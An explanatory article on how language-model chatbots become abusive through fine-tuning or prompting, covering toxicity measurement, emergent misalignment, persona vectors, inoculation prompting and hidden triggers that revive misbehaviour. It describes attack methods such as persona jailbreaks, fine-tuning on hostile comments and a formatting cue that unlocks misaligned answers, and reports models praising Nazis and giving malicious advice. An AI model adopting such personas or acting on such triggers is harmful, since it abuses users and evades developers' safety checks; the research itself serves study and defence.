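# Toxic chatbots made from language models by fine-tuning or prompting, and the automation of abusive conversation

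## What counts as a toxic chatbot and how toxicity is measured

A toxic chatbot is one that often produces language that is abusive or harmful to a reader, such as insults, threats, harassment or hate speech. Most chatbots now run on language models, and the companies behind the best-known models train them to be polite. Someone who wants an abusive chatbot can train a model further on abusive text (fine-tuning) or give it written instructions to be abusive (prompting). Chatbots also become abusive without anyone intending it, and some of the best-known cases involve bots that their makers meant to be friendly.

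### Language models and the two ways of changing them

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a large amount of existing text. It stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which learns to predict what comes next in a text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, usually in the same tone, and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. In post-training, developers show the model good answers, reward the answers that people prefer and penalise the rest. This produces an aligned model, which usually answers ordinary requests helpfully and refuses harmful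 ones.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. Developers use it in post-training, and other people can use it afterwards for their own purposes. To make a chatbot, they collect pairs, each made up of the last few turns of a conversation and the reply that followed, and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less computing power, trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have also offered model customisation as a service (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026, *Optimus*).

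Prompting steers a model through its input text without changing its weights. The input may be a single question, or it may include a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation. A system prompt can give the model a persona, or character to play. Jailbreaking is prompting meant to get past a model's safeguards. A prompt works only while it is in the input, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects persist without any instruction.

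### Toxic, hateful, harassing or merely rude

Hate speech is narrower than toxic language. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of it as communication that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. Harassment can have any target. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reference page for its content classifier, lists hate and harassment as separate categories and adds another for harassment that includes violence or serious harm. Repeatedly insulting a man about his work is therefore harassment but not hate speech. Hate speech can also be polite, as in a courteous proposal to strip a religious minority of the vote. In a hate campaign, people coordinate to flood a person or a community with hateful messages.

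Rudeness is harder to classify because much of it does no harm. Discourse, a maker of forum software, warns in its documentation that Perspective API at its default settings will flag an affectionate message to a friend if it contains a swear word. Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was for years the standard tool in this research. Under Jigsaw's published definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections. First, toxic posts often hold readers' attention, and in one experiment people spent less time on social media after researchers removed such posts from their feeds. Second, Jigsaw's instructions let the annotators who labelled its training examples mark a comment as toxic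 if it was either rude or likely to make other users leave, so the classifier learned a broader definition than the published one, which requires both.

Annotators often disagree about what is toxic, and carelessness only partly explains why. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Half the ratings of each post came from members of the group it concerned. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but the reverse was more common for posts about Asians. Adding a surrounding conversation also changed some ratings, from harmless to toxic for some posts about Muslims and from toxic to harmless for some posts about Jewish people.

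Membership of a group does not settle whether a text is toxic either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that the targeted groups have taken back for their own use, argues that a simple split into insiders and outsiders hides differences within each community. It also cites earlier work in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after training. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces some of the disagreement to the ambiguity of language and some to beliefs and lived experience that demographic labels do not capture. *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set on toxic reasoning in context, sorts its own annotators' disagreements into four categories: plain errors, cases where both answers were right, disagreements forced by an earlier one, and cases that fitted none of these. A study that reduces annotators' votes to a single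 label per text loses this information, and its toxicity rate then depends partly on which annotators it hired.

### Built to abuse, manipulated, or abusive by accident

Some chatbots are abusive by design. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on hostile Reddit comments and used it as the attacker in their experiments.

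Outsiders can also make a chatbot toxic against its maker's wishes. Microsoft's Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, where users fed it abuse, and the company soon took it down. Planting harmful examples in data that a model will learn from is called data poisoning. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot also manipulates it, but through its input and only for that conversation.

A chatbot can become toxic without an attacker if its developer trains it on forum conversations and some of them are vicious. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent comments from 4chan's politics board to a small version of Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot. About 8.4% of the exchanges ended in a toxic reply, and in well over half of those the original comment had scored as non-toxic. Toxic comments were more likely to draw a toxic reply (11.3%, against 7.3% for non-toxic comments), but there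 were many more non-toxic comments. Some of the comments scored as non-toxic were probably also hostile in ways that the scoring tool misses.

All three kinds of bot can produce the same insult, but the right test depends on the kind. For a bot that is abusive by design or by accident, the natural measure is how often ordinary input draws a toxic reply. To measure resistance to manipulation, testers need to count how often deliberate attempts to make the bot abusive succeed.

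### Classifiers, language-model judges and human raters

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text or labels it as toxic or not. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1, and the researcher chooses a threshold above which the text counts as toxic. Si and colleagues set it at 0.5, while others have used 0.7, so a reply that scores 0.6 would count as toxic only under the lower threshold. According to Hartmann and colleagues, many researchers do not report their choice. The score is neither a probability nor a measure of severity, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a mixture unlike any real conversation.

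Perspective also scores each text by itself, so "Yes, all of them" gets the same score whether it answers a question about library books or one about whom to deport. To account for context, Cheruvu and colleagues call a chatbot toxic if its replies could cause harm or distress when read together with the last few turns. Scoring without context tends to miss implied hate and to flag people who quote abuse to oppose it. Scores can also differ between languages. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

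A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that a researcher instructs to judge whether a reply is toxic. The researcher can supply a definition of toxicity and the preceding conversation, which removes two of Perspective's limits. Some methods have features of both a judge and a classifier. For example, Cheruvu and colleagues ask an aligned model whether it would be safe to write the next turn of a conversation, and label the conversation toxic if the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5.

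Researchers have to check each time how far they can trust a judge by comparing its labels with people's. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable chatbot behaviour, six annotators and a judge labelled 90 replies. The judge agreed with the humans 86.7% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. That is about as well as a judge can do on this kind of comparison, but the sample was small and the labels followed only one set of rules.

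*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results. Six models from 2024 and 2025 judged answers to about 350 prompts in English and five other languages. They were more consistent on violence and crime than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where only one judge called most of the answers unsafe. Newer models may do better, but high agreement can still be misleading when nearly every verdict is "safe", because verdicts then often match by chance. Two judges who each say "safe" at random 95% of the time will agree in 90.5% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. On the advice prompts, one judge gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09.

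Human raters remain the standard against which both kinds of program are judged. They are slow and expensive, and their ratings also need a threshold. Suvarna and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 and counted anything above 3 as toxic. Agreement among their raters, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group the posts concerned. A program that reproduces the human label in such data therefore reproduces one way of resolving the raters' disagreements.

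### Precision, recall and a worked correction

Precision and recall describe a classifier's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. A higher threshold for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall, because the classifier flags only the clearest cases.

The response toxicity rate is the share of inputs to which a chatbot gives a reply that a classifier labels toxic. It is a count of flags, and precision and recall make it possible to estimate how many toxic replies lie behind them. Multiplying the flagged share by precision removes the false alarms. Dividing by recall adds back the toxic replies that the classifier missed:

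true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

Weeks and colleagues tuned their toxicity classifier for precision, knowing that it would tend to undercount toxic replies. It had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 65.9%, and it flagged 21.98% of a chatbot's replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag about 220, of which about 211 would be toxic and 9 would be false alarms. Those 211 are only 65.9% of all the toxic replies, so there are about 320 in total, a true rate of about 32%.

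The estimate holds only if the error rates carry over to the new data, and the classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments but applied to chatbot replies. The estimate depends most on recall. With precision unchanged, the true rate would be 42% if recall on the replies were 50%, and 26% if it were 80%. Weeks and colleagues also report an F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, of 83.8%, but their precision and recall give 78.1%. If the recall figure is the wrong one, the true rate is closer to 28%.

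Precision also depends on how common toxic text is in the data. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 in every 1,000 clean replies hardly distorts a toxicity rate of 20%, but with a chatbot that is never toxic, it produces a rate of 0.3% made up entirely of false positives. Very low published rates are therefore suspect, and the correction above cannot fix them unless someone has measured precision on similarly clean data.

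### Why rates from different studies cannot be ranked

The choice of inputs alone can change which of two chatbots ranks as more toxic. Si and colleagues tested two chatbots with the same classifier and threshold. When responding to comments from 4chan, the small BlenderBot gave toxic replies 8.4% of the time and a bot trained on Twitter data did so 7.0% of the time. With comments from Reddit's politics forum, the rates were 2.0% for BlenderBot and 3.6% for the Twitter-trained bot.

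Toxicity scores can also change because the measuring tool has changed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models on a public benchmark. Such checks will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts for historical comparison. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers alongside them. They also want anyone who uses a language model as a judge to publish its settings and instructions.

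The attack success rate is the share of test conversations in which the model produces the harmful behaviour sought. Comparing rates across studies can be misleading because studies differ in how many tries they allow. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the other had one. If a request succeeds once in 100 tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model with a reputation for safety. When each request was tried 50 times, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

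Comparisons within one study are safer, since every system can be tested with the same inputs, judge and number of tries. But the judge may still err more on one system's style of writing than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each misbehave exactly half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. It catches 90% of the first system's bad outputs and wrongly flags 30% of its good ones; for the second system, the figures are 76% and 16%. The judge's errors alone make the measured rates differ, at 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies report a judge's error rates separately for each system tested, which jailbreaking studies rarely do.

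## How training and prompting change what a model says

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the chat software draws the next token from those probabilities. A chatbot is abusive when abusive continuations have a high probability, and both fine-tuning and prompting can raise that probability.

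### The training objective

Fine-tuning a chatbot uses pairs of a conversational context c and a reply, whose tokens are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Training adjusts the weights to maximise

Σ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token of every reply. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next, given the context and the reply so far. Added up over one reply, the terms give the log probability of the whole reply. The tokens of the context usually do not count towards the sum, so the model learns to write the answer and not the post that provoked it.

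Because the sum uses logarithms, improbable tokens affect it most. If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to an insult in the data, that token contributes −4.6 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it contributes −0.7, and raising the probability from there to 0.99 adds only about 0.7. Early training on abusive replies therefore mostly makes rare insults common. Since the probabilities at each position must add up to 1, the apology or refusal that used to fill that position becomes less likely.

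The formula has no term for politeness, so the same procedure makes a polite help-desk bot if the training replies are polite. The sum is highest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 30% of the replies to a certain kind of post are abusive, a perfectly fitted model will answer such posts abusively about 30% of the time.

However, a model uses the same weights for every kind of post, so an update that makes one reply more probable also changes the replies to other posts. Nobody can work out from the formula how far the change will spread.

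### Why LoRA is cheap

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + BA

in its place, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, and training changes only these two. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they hold 65,536 weights between them, or 0.4% as many. Training needs extra memory for each weight that it changes, to store the direction of the next adjustment and a running record of earlier ones, and LoRA avoids nearly all of this. The finished A and B also make a small file, which anyone can add to their own copy of the same model.

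The rank, which is the number of columns in B, limits what the update can do. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the update can only add one fixed vector to a layer's output, scaled according to the input. Even that can change a model's general manner. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used a rank-1 update to train a 14-billion-parameter model on reckless financial advice, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to money.

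### Prompting as conditioning

Pre-training text comes from many kinds of writer, and a model predicts the next word better if its predictions depend on who seems to be writing. A prompt supplies evidence about the writer. With the weights fixed, the probability of a reply is a weighted average over the speakers s that the model can imitate:

p(reply | context) = Σ p(reply | s, context) × p(s | context)

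By Bayes' rule, the weight p(s | context) is proportional to p(context | s) × p(s). The first factor is the probability that speaker s would produce the context, and the second is the prior probability of that speaker.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly abusive examples in the context can make a model hostile. Suppose the model can imitate only two speakers, one hostile and one ordinary, and the hostile one has a prior probability of 0.001. Each abusive example is 200 times as likely under the hostile speaker as under the ordinary one. The odds of the hostile speaker start at 1 to 999, and one example raises them to 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. A second example raises them to 40,000 to 999, or about 98%. Fine-tuning on abuse raises the prior instead, so the bot is hostile without any cue. Safety training lowers the prior, so a user needs more examples to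 reach the same probability.

| Prior of the hostile speaker | No examples | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (after safety training) | 0.001% | 0.2% | 29% | 99% |
| 0.001 (starting case) | 0.1% | 17% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 (after fine-tuning on abuse) | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real models follow this pattern surprisingly closely in at least one kind of test. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether it would make statements typical of a given personality, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They put up to 128 answers in character into the prompt first. They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as they process text. One equation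 described both interventions:

log odds of the persona = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ + am

Here b is the prior, N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and the other letters are constants fitted to the model. On held-out data, the equation's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98. The effects of examples and steering add together, and a small change in either can flip the answers when the odds are near even.

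The exponent α means that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the second example adds less than the first and the toy example is too steep. If α were 0.5, two examples would raise the probability of the hostile speaker to about 64%, not 98%. The test also used yes-or-no questions about a persona rather than open conversation, and it treated each persona as either present or absent. In one other small model, steering had no clear effect.

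If prompting works by identifying a speaker, harmful text should matter only as far as it reveals who is speaking. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this. It put the same sort of narrowly harmful answers into prompts in two ways, as earlier behaviour for the model to continue or as evidence for it to consult. Broadly harmful answers became more common when the prompt presented the text as earlier behaviour, though not in every model. Hostile posts in a moderator's queue are evidence about other people, but they become evidence about the bot if the prompt presents them as its own earlier turns.

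### Emergent misalignment

The toy example leads to a stronger prediction about fine-tuning. If training on one kind of bad behaviour raises the prior of a bad speaker, the model should misbehave on unrelated subjects too. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported this effect and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security holes, without warning the user. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

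In two control experiments, models stayed normal when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depended on whether the code implied a malicious author.

An expanded version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, with further training sets such as bad medical and sporting advice. In *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, a collection of reactions from the Science Media Centre, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute called the method sound but considered the practical risk limited. He said that training on harmless data almost never had this effect, and that people with bad intentions could already fine-tune a model to misbehave however they liked.

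The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four models and had GPT-4o score their answers to open questions for alignment, from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 42 and GPT-4o from 93 to 68. Qwen3.5, a much newer open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, fell from 89 to 54, while a version of the same model trained on secure code scored 84.

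Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that insecure code is only one of many ways to produce the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and the advice in each field made it broadly malicious. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training reacted in much the same way, so the effect cannot be just the loss of learned refusals. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written example, which suggests that the training drew on something the model already contained.

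Misalignment in these studies overlaps with toxicity but is a different measure. Wang and colleagues counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts, so a calm recommendation to commit fraud would count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models trained on thirteen data sets and found that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. This misalignment also differs from jailbreaking. The models Rao and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but their handling of a standard set of harmful requests changed little.

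Wang and colleagues found the misalignment easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. Rao and colleagues saw an even faster recovery, after 40 examples, and at first the repaired model also seemed to resist a second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the repaired model could become misaligned again. Answer length may have influenced other quick repairs too.

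### Persona features and persona vectors

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the original model with each. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment.

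The strongest of the ten features activated when ordinary text contained toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to normal GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The rise in its activity distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model's answers still scored 0% for misalignment. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

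The toxic persona feature was also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a character, so fine-tuning on bad advice and prompting with an evil role both activate at least one of the same features. For prompting, the evidence is only a correlation. Steering experiments show that the feature affects how fine-tuned models behave, but the study did not test whether removing it during a jailbreak would make the jailbreak fail.

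Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with less than 0.5% for harmless advice on the same subjects. Steering the normal version of the largest model with a single feature, one for harmful jailbreak personas, raised its rate to 62%. Subtracting features lowered the rate in some fine-tuned models to about 1%.

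These are the best results from a wide search. Only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected caused any misalignment. In three of the models, the selected features produced misalignment at average rates of 2% to 5%, still well above the 0.2% or less from random features. A bigger problem for the theory is that the features that fine-tuning had raised most were not the ones that worked best in steering, and some features that could make a normal model malicious did not correct a malicious one. A feature can therefore be sufficient to cause bad behaviour without being the main way fine-tuning caused it.

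Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, starts from prompting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models from people's preferences, describes the method. The researcher supplies a plain description of a trait, such as "evil". An automated procedure prompts the model to show the trait in one set of answers and to avoid it in another, and averages the activations for each set. The persona vector is the difference:

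v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding a multiple of a trait's vector v to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. A developer can also measure how far the activations lie along v to detect a change in the model's character without waiting for bad answers.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on persona vectors, recounts Chen and colleagues' finding that these vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. This links prompting and training more directly than the toxic persona feature does, because prompts alone define the vector, yet it still describes the changes that training causes. *Where is the Mind?* also notes that fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant vector b to a model's activations. If b equals αv, a multiple of the persona vector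 v, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation. This condition is strict, and real fine-tuning will usually change other things as well.

Other work supports parts of this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the "evil" vector developed mostly early in a model's original training, so the character is there before anyone fine-tunes or prompts the model. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared activations for the same inputs under different instructions and found that simple shifts and stretches of the activations reproduced most of a prompt's effect, which would explain why adding a vector can substitute for a prompt. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations on each question before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterward.

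How far a trained persona spreads beyond its training prompts also seems predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often models showed a persona on prompts like those in training and on other prompts. The two rates often rose together along a regular curve. An unsafe persona spread more readily when training changed only the early layers than when it changed only the later ones.

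Persona vectors have limits as a way to control a model's traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that some traits hardly respond to the standard method and that pairs of traits can interfere with each other. The paper leaves open whether a vector represents the same trait in a different model, or in the same model after fine-tuning.

### Inoculation prompting

Chen and colleagues also steered models towards a bad trait while training them on bad data, and the models then picked up less of that trait. Inoculation prompting gets a similar result. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training example, and leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

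Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) tried this on toxic conversation. They took Reddit posts in which people invite others to change their minds, and chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic. These replies averaged 0.36 on OpenAI's harassment scale, which runs from 0 to 1. They trained a small base model, Qwen-2-7B, to write such replies, using a neutral instruction for some versions and an instruction to be rude or harassing for others.

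Four of the five rude instructions used in training lowered the finished model's harassment scores, compared with neutral training followed by a request for civility during use. The fifth, which asked for text that would trigger a moderation filter, did not work. Instructions for extreme rudeness worked better than milder ones. The finished models were also slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the program that judged persuasiveness scored civil replies higher.

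In terms of speakers, the instruction explains the abuse. Once the context has called for a hostile reply, a hostile reply in the data is no surprise, and training has little reason to raise the prior. Wichers and colleagues put this as an equation. Let T* be the level of the trait in the training data, and Tₛ the level that the instruction draws from the model before training. The change that remains after training, once the instruction is gone, is

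change = k × (T* − Tₛ)

where k is the share of the learned change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Take the Reddit data, with T* at 0.36, and suppose that k is 1. If a rude instruction already brought the untrained model to 0.30, training would add only 0.06. With a neutral instruction and a starting level of 0.02, it would add 0.34. (The 0.30 and 0.02 are invented.) In a separate test with other traits, such as brevity and playfulness, k was usually close to 1.

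The equation predicts that the instructions that draw out the most abuse before training will protect best. Across the instructions in the Reddit experiment, the correlation between abuse drawn out and protection was 0.69. The equation also predicts a side effect that Wichers and colleagues observed with other traits. When they inoculated a model against playfulness, the model also failed to learn empathy, because playful replies tend to be warm.

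Inoculation shows that a prompt can have part of the effect that a change in the weights would otherwise have. This would be expected if both acted on the same internal features, but the Reddit experiment measured only the model's replies, not its internals. Early tests suggested that the protection fades with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to, though it made the Reddit model less likely to do so.

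### Where training and prompting part ways

In the toy example, fine-tuning changes only the prior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that fine-tuning can also change which cues count as evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were about 2% and 43%.

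GPT-4o without this training gives no misaligned answers under that formatting instruction, so the training created the trigger. If we treat the misalignment rate as the probability of a bad speaker, a rise from 0.4% to 25% means the instruction multiplied the odds by more than 80. The toy example needed an openly abusive message to do that, but here a harmless formatting request was enough because it resembled the setting in which the model had learned to behave badly.

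Later training on good examples did not fully remove the trigger. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations looked normal on standard questions. With the formatting instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the instruction.

Inoculation has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of ordinary examples. When they asked for its name in the format that marked those answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation reduced this to near zero in most training runs. Restoring the inoculation instruction raised it to nearly 100%, and in some runs an instruction with the opposite meaning also brought back the Hitler persona. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used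 an invented word as the inoculation cue, and a negated version of the instruction often triggered the bad behaviour there too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a reason. The prompts that bring back the behaviour most strongly produce activations close to those of the inoculation instruction, and this closeness predicts the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording does.

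A fine-tuned bot can therefore pass a toxicity test and still be abusive when prompts resemble its training data. The test would need to include such prompts, but outsiders have often never seen the data.

Training and prompting can also produce similar answers while leaving the model in different internal states. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and assert things that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to tell true statements from false ones, scaled so that 0 was typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning on answers in character raised the score of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05. Training of the kind that causes emergent misalignment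 raised the score of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the character model stood by 14% of the false claims that the researchers had scripted for it, and the misaligned model stood by 56%.

Prompting and ordinary character training both changed what the model wrote but left its representation of truth largely in place. This similarity may come partly from the design, since the fine-tuned characters also had the character prompt in their input during the tests. The historical characters and the misaligned models were also tested on different statements, so the figures of 0.05 and 0.28 can be compared only roughly. Even so, different kinds of fine-tuning seem to have quite different effects. Training a model to play a rude character may do little more than a prompt does, while training it on covertly harmful answers can change its representation of truth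 more.

Costa and Vicente found another effect of fine-tuning that prompting cannot have, because it involves damage to the weights. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 different characters. GPT-4o gave the most extreme possible answer 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The insecure code also made each character's repeated answers less consistent. In Qwen3, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions than before fine-tuning. These results suggest that harmful fine-tuning not only leads a model to adopt a worse character but also makes its characters cruder and harder to tell apart. However, much of the inconsistency also appeared after harmless fine-tuning.

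They also cite work by Li and colleagues that compared fine-tuning and prompting more directly. How close a question's activations were to those of the training data before fine-tuning predicted how often the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer. Prompting a model to play an evil persona produced a different pattern, which is hard to explain if both methods simply switch on one general evil character.

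The largest gap in this research, for toxic chatbots, is that language models wrote nearly all the data sets that produce emergent misalignment, whereas people who build abusive bots have mostly used real forum posts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on faulty answers and insecure code written by people, and this hardly activated the toxic persona feature. The misaligned answers came mostly from models that had become incoherent. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on questions and answers that a model had written from those pages reliably made models malicious, but training on the pages themselves did not.

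Neither study trained on abusive conversations, which have a question-and-answer form that web pages lack. Training a bot on such conversations may well activate the toxic persona feature, but the bot could also learn to insult people without it, because training favors any change in the weights that makes the insults more probable.

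## Experiments that used prompts alone

In these experiments, researchers changed only the text that the model read: a single message, a persona in the system prompt, someone's earlier posts, or the conversation so far. The oldest experiments date from 2022 and 2023, so their results come from models that are now several generations old.

### Ordinary messages to early chatbots

In 2022, Si and colleagues tested two chatbots that predated instruction-following models. They used a million comments from 4chan and a million from Reddit, each as the start of a new conversation. The chatbots gave toxic replies to about 8% of the 4chan comments. Many of the harmless-looking comments that drew toxic replies from the small BlenderBot were about race, gender or politics, and many were questions. Some were generic questions that contained a rare word, and the researchers suspected that the bot answered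 these more or less at random.

They then fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, to write new messages of this harmless-looking kind. They did not change the target bots, so the experiment still tested only the effect of prompts. The new messages drew toxic replies from the Twitter-trained bot 23.5% of the time, compared with 3.7% for ordinary non-toxic comments from 4chan. With BlenderBot, the rates were 2.7% for the new messages and 7.3% for the ordinary comments. The best versions of the attacking model drew toxic replies from three other bots, which had not been used to train it, between 4% and 10.7% of the time. A safety filter reduced the attack's success rate to between 0.5% and 3.8%, but it also made the bots much less useful.

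### Personas and permissive instructions in ChatGPT

By March 2023, developers who built on ChatGPT could write their own system prompts. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) used these prompts to assign 90 personas to GPT-3.5. Most were historical figures, 12 were ordinary names, and nine were generic characters such as a good person or a nasty person. The researchers asked each persona for remarks, mostly negative ones, on about 120 subjects, including countries, religions and professions. They kept the highest Perspective score from five replies. Each persona also completed 2,000 unfinished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text from the web. In all, the model wrote more than 500,000 texts.

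| Persona | Toxicity of remarks | Probability of answering a hostile request | Toxicity of completed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

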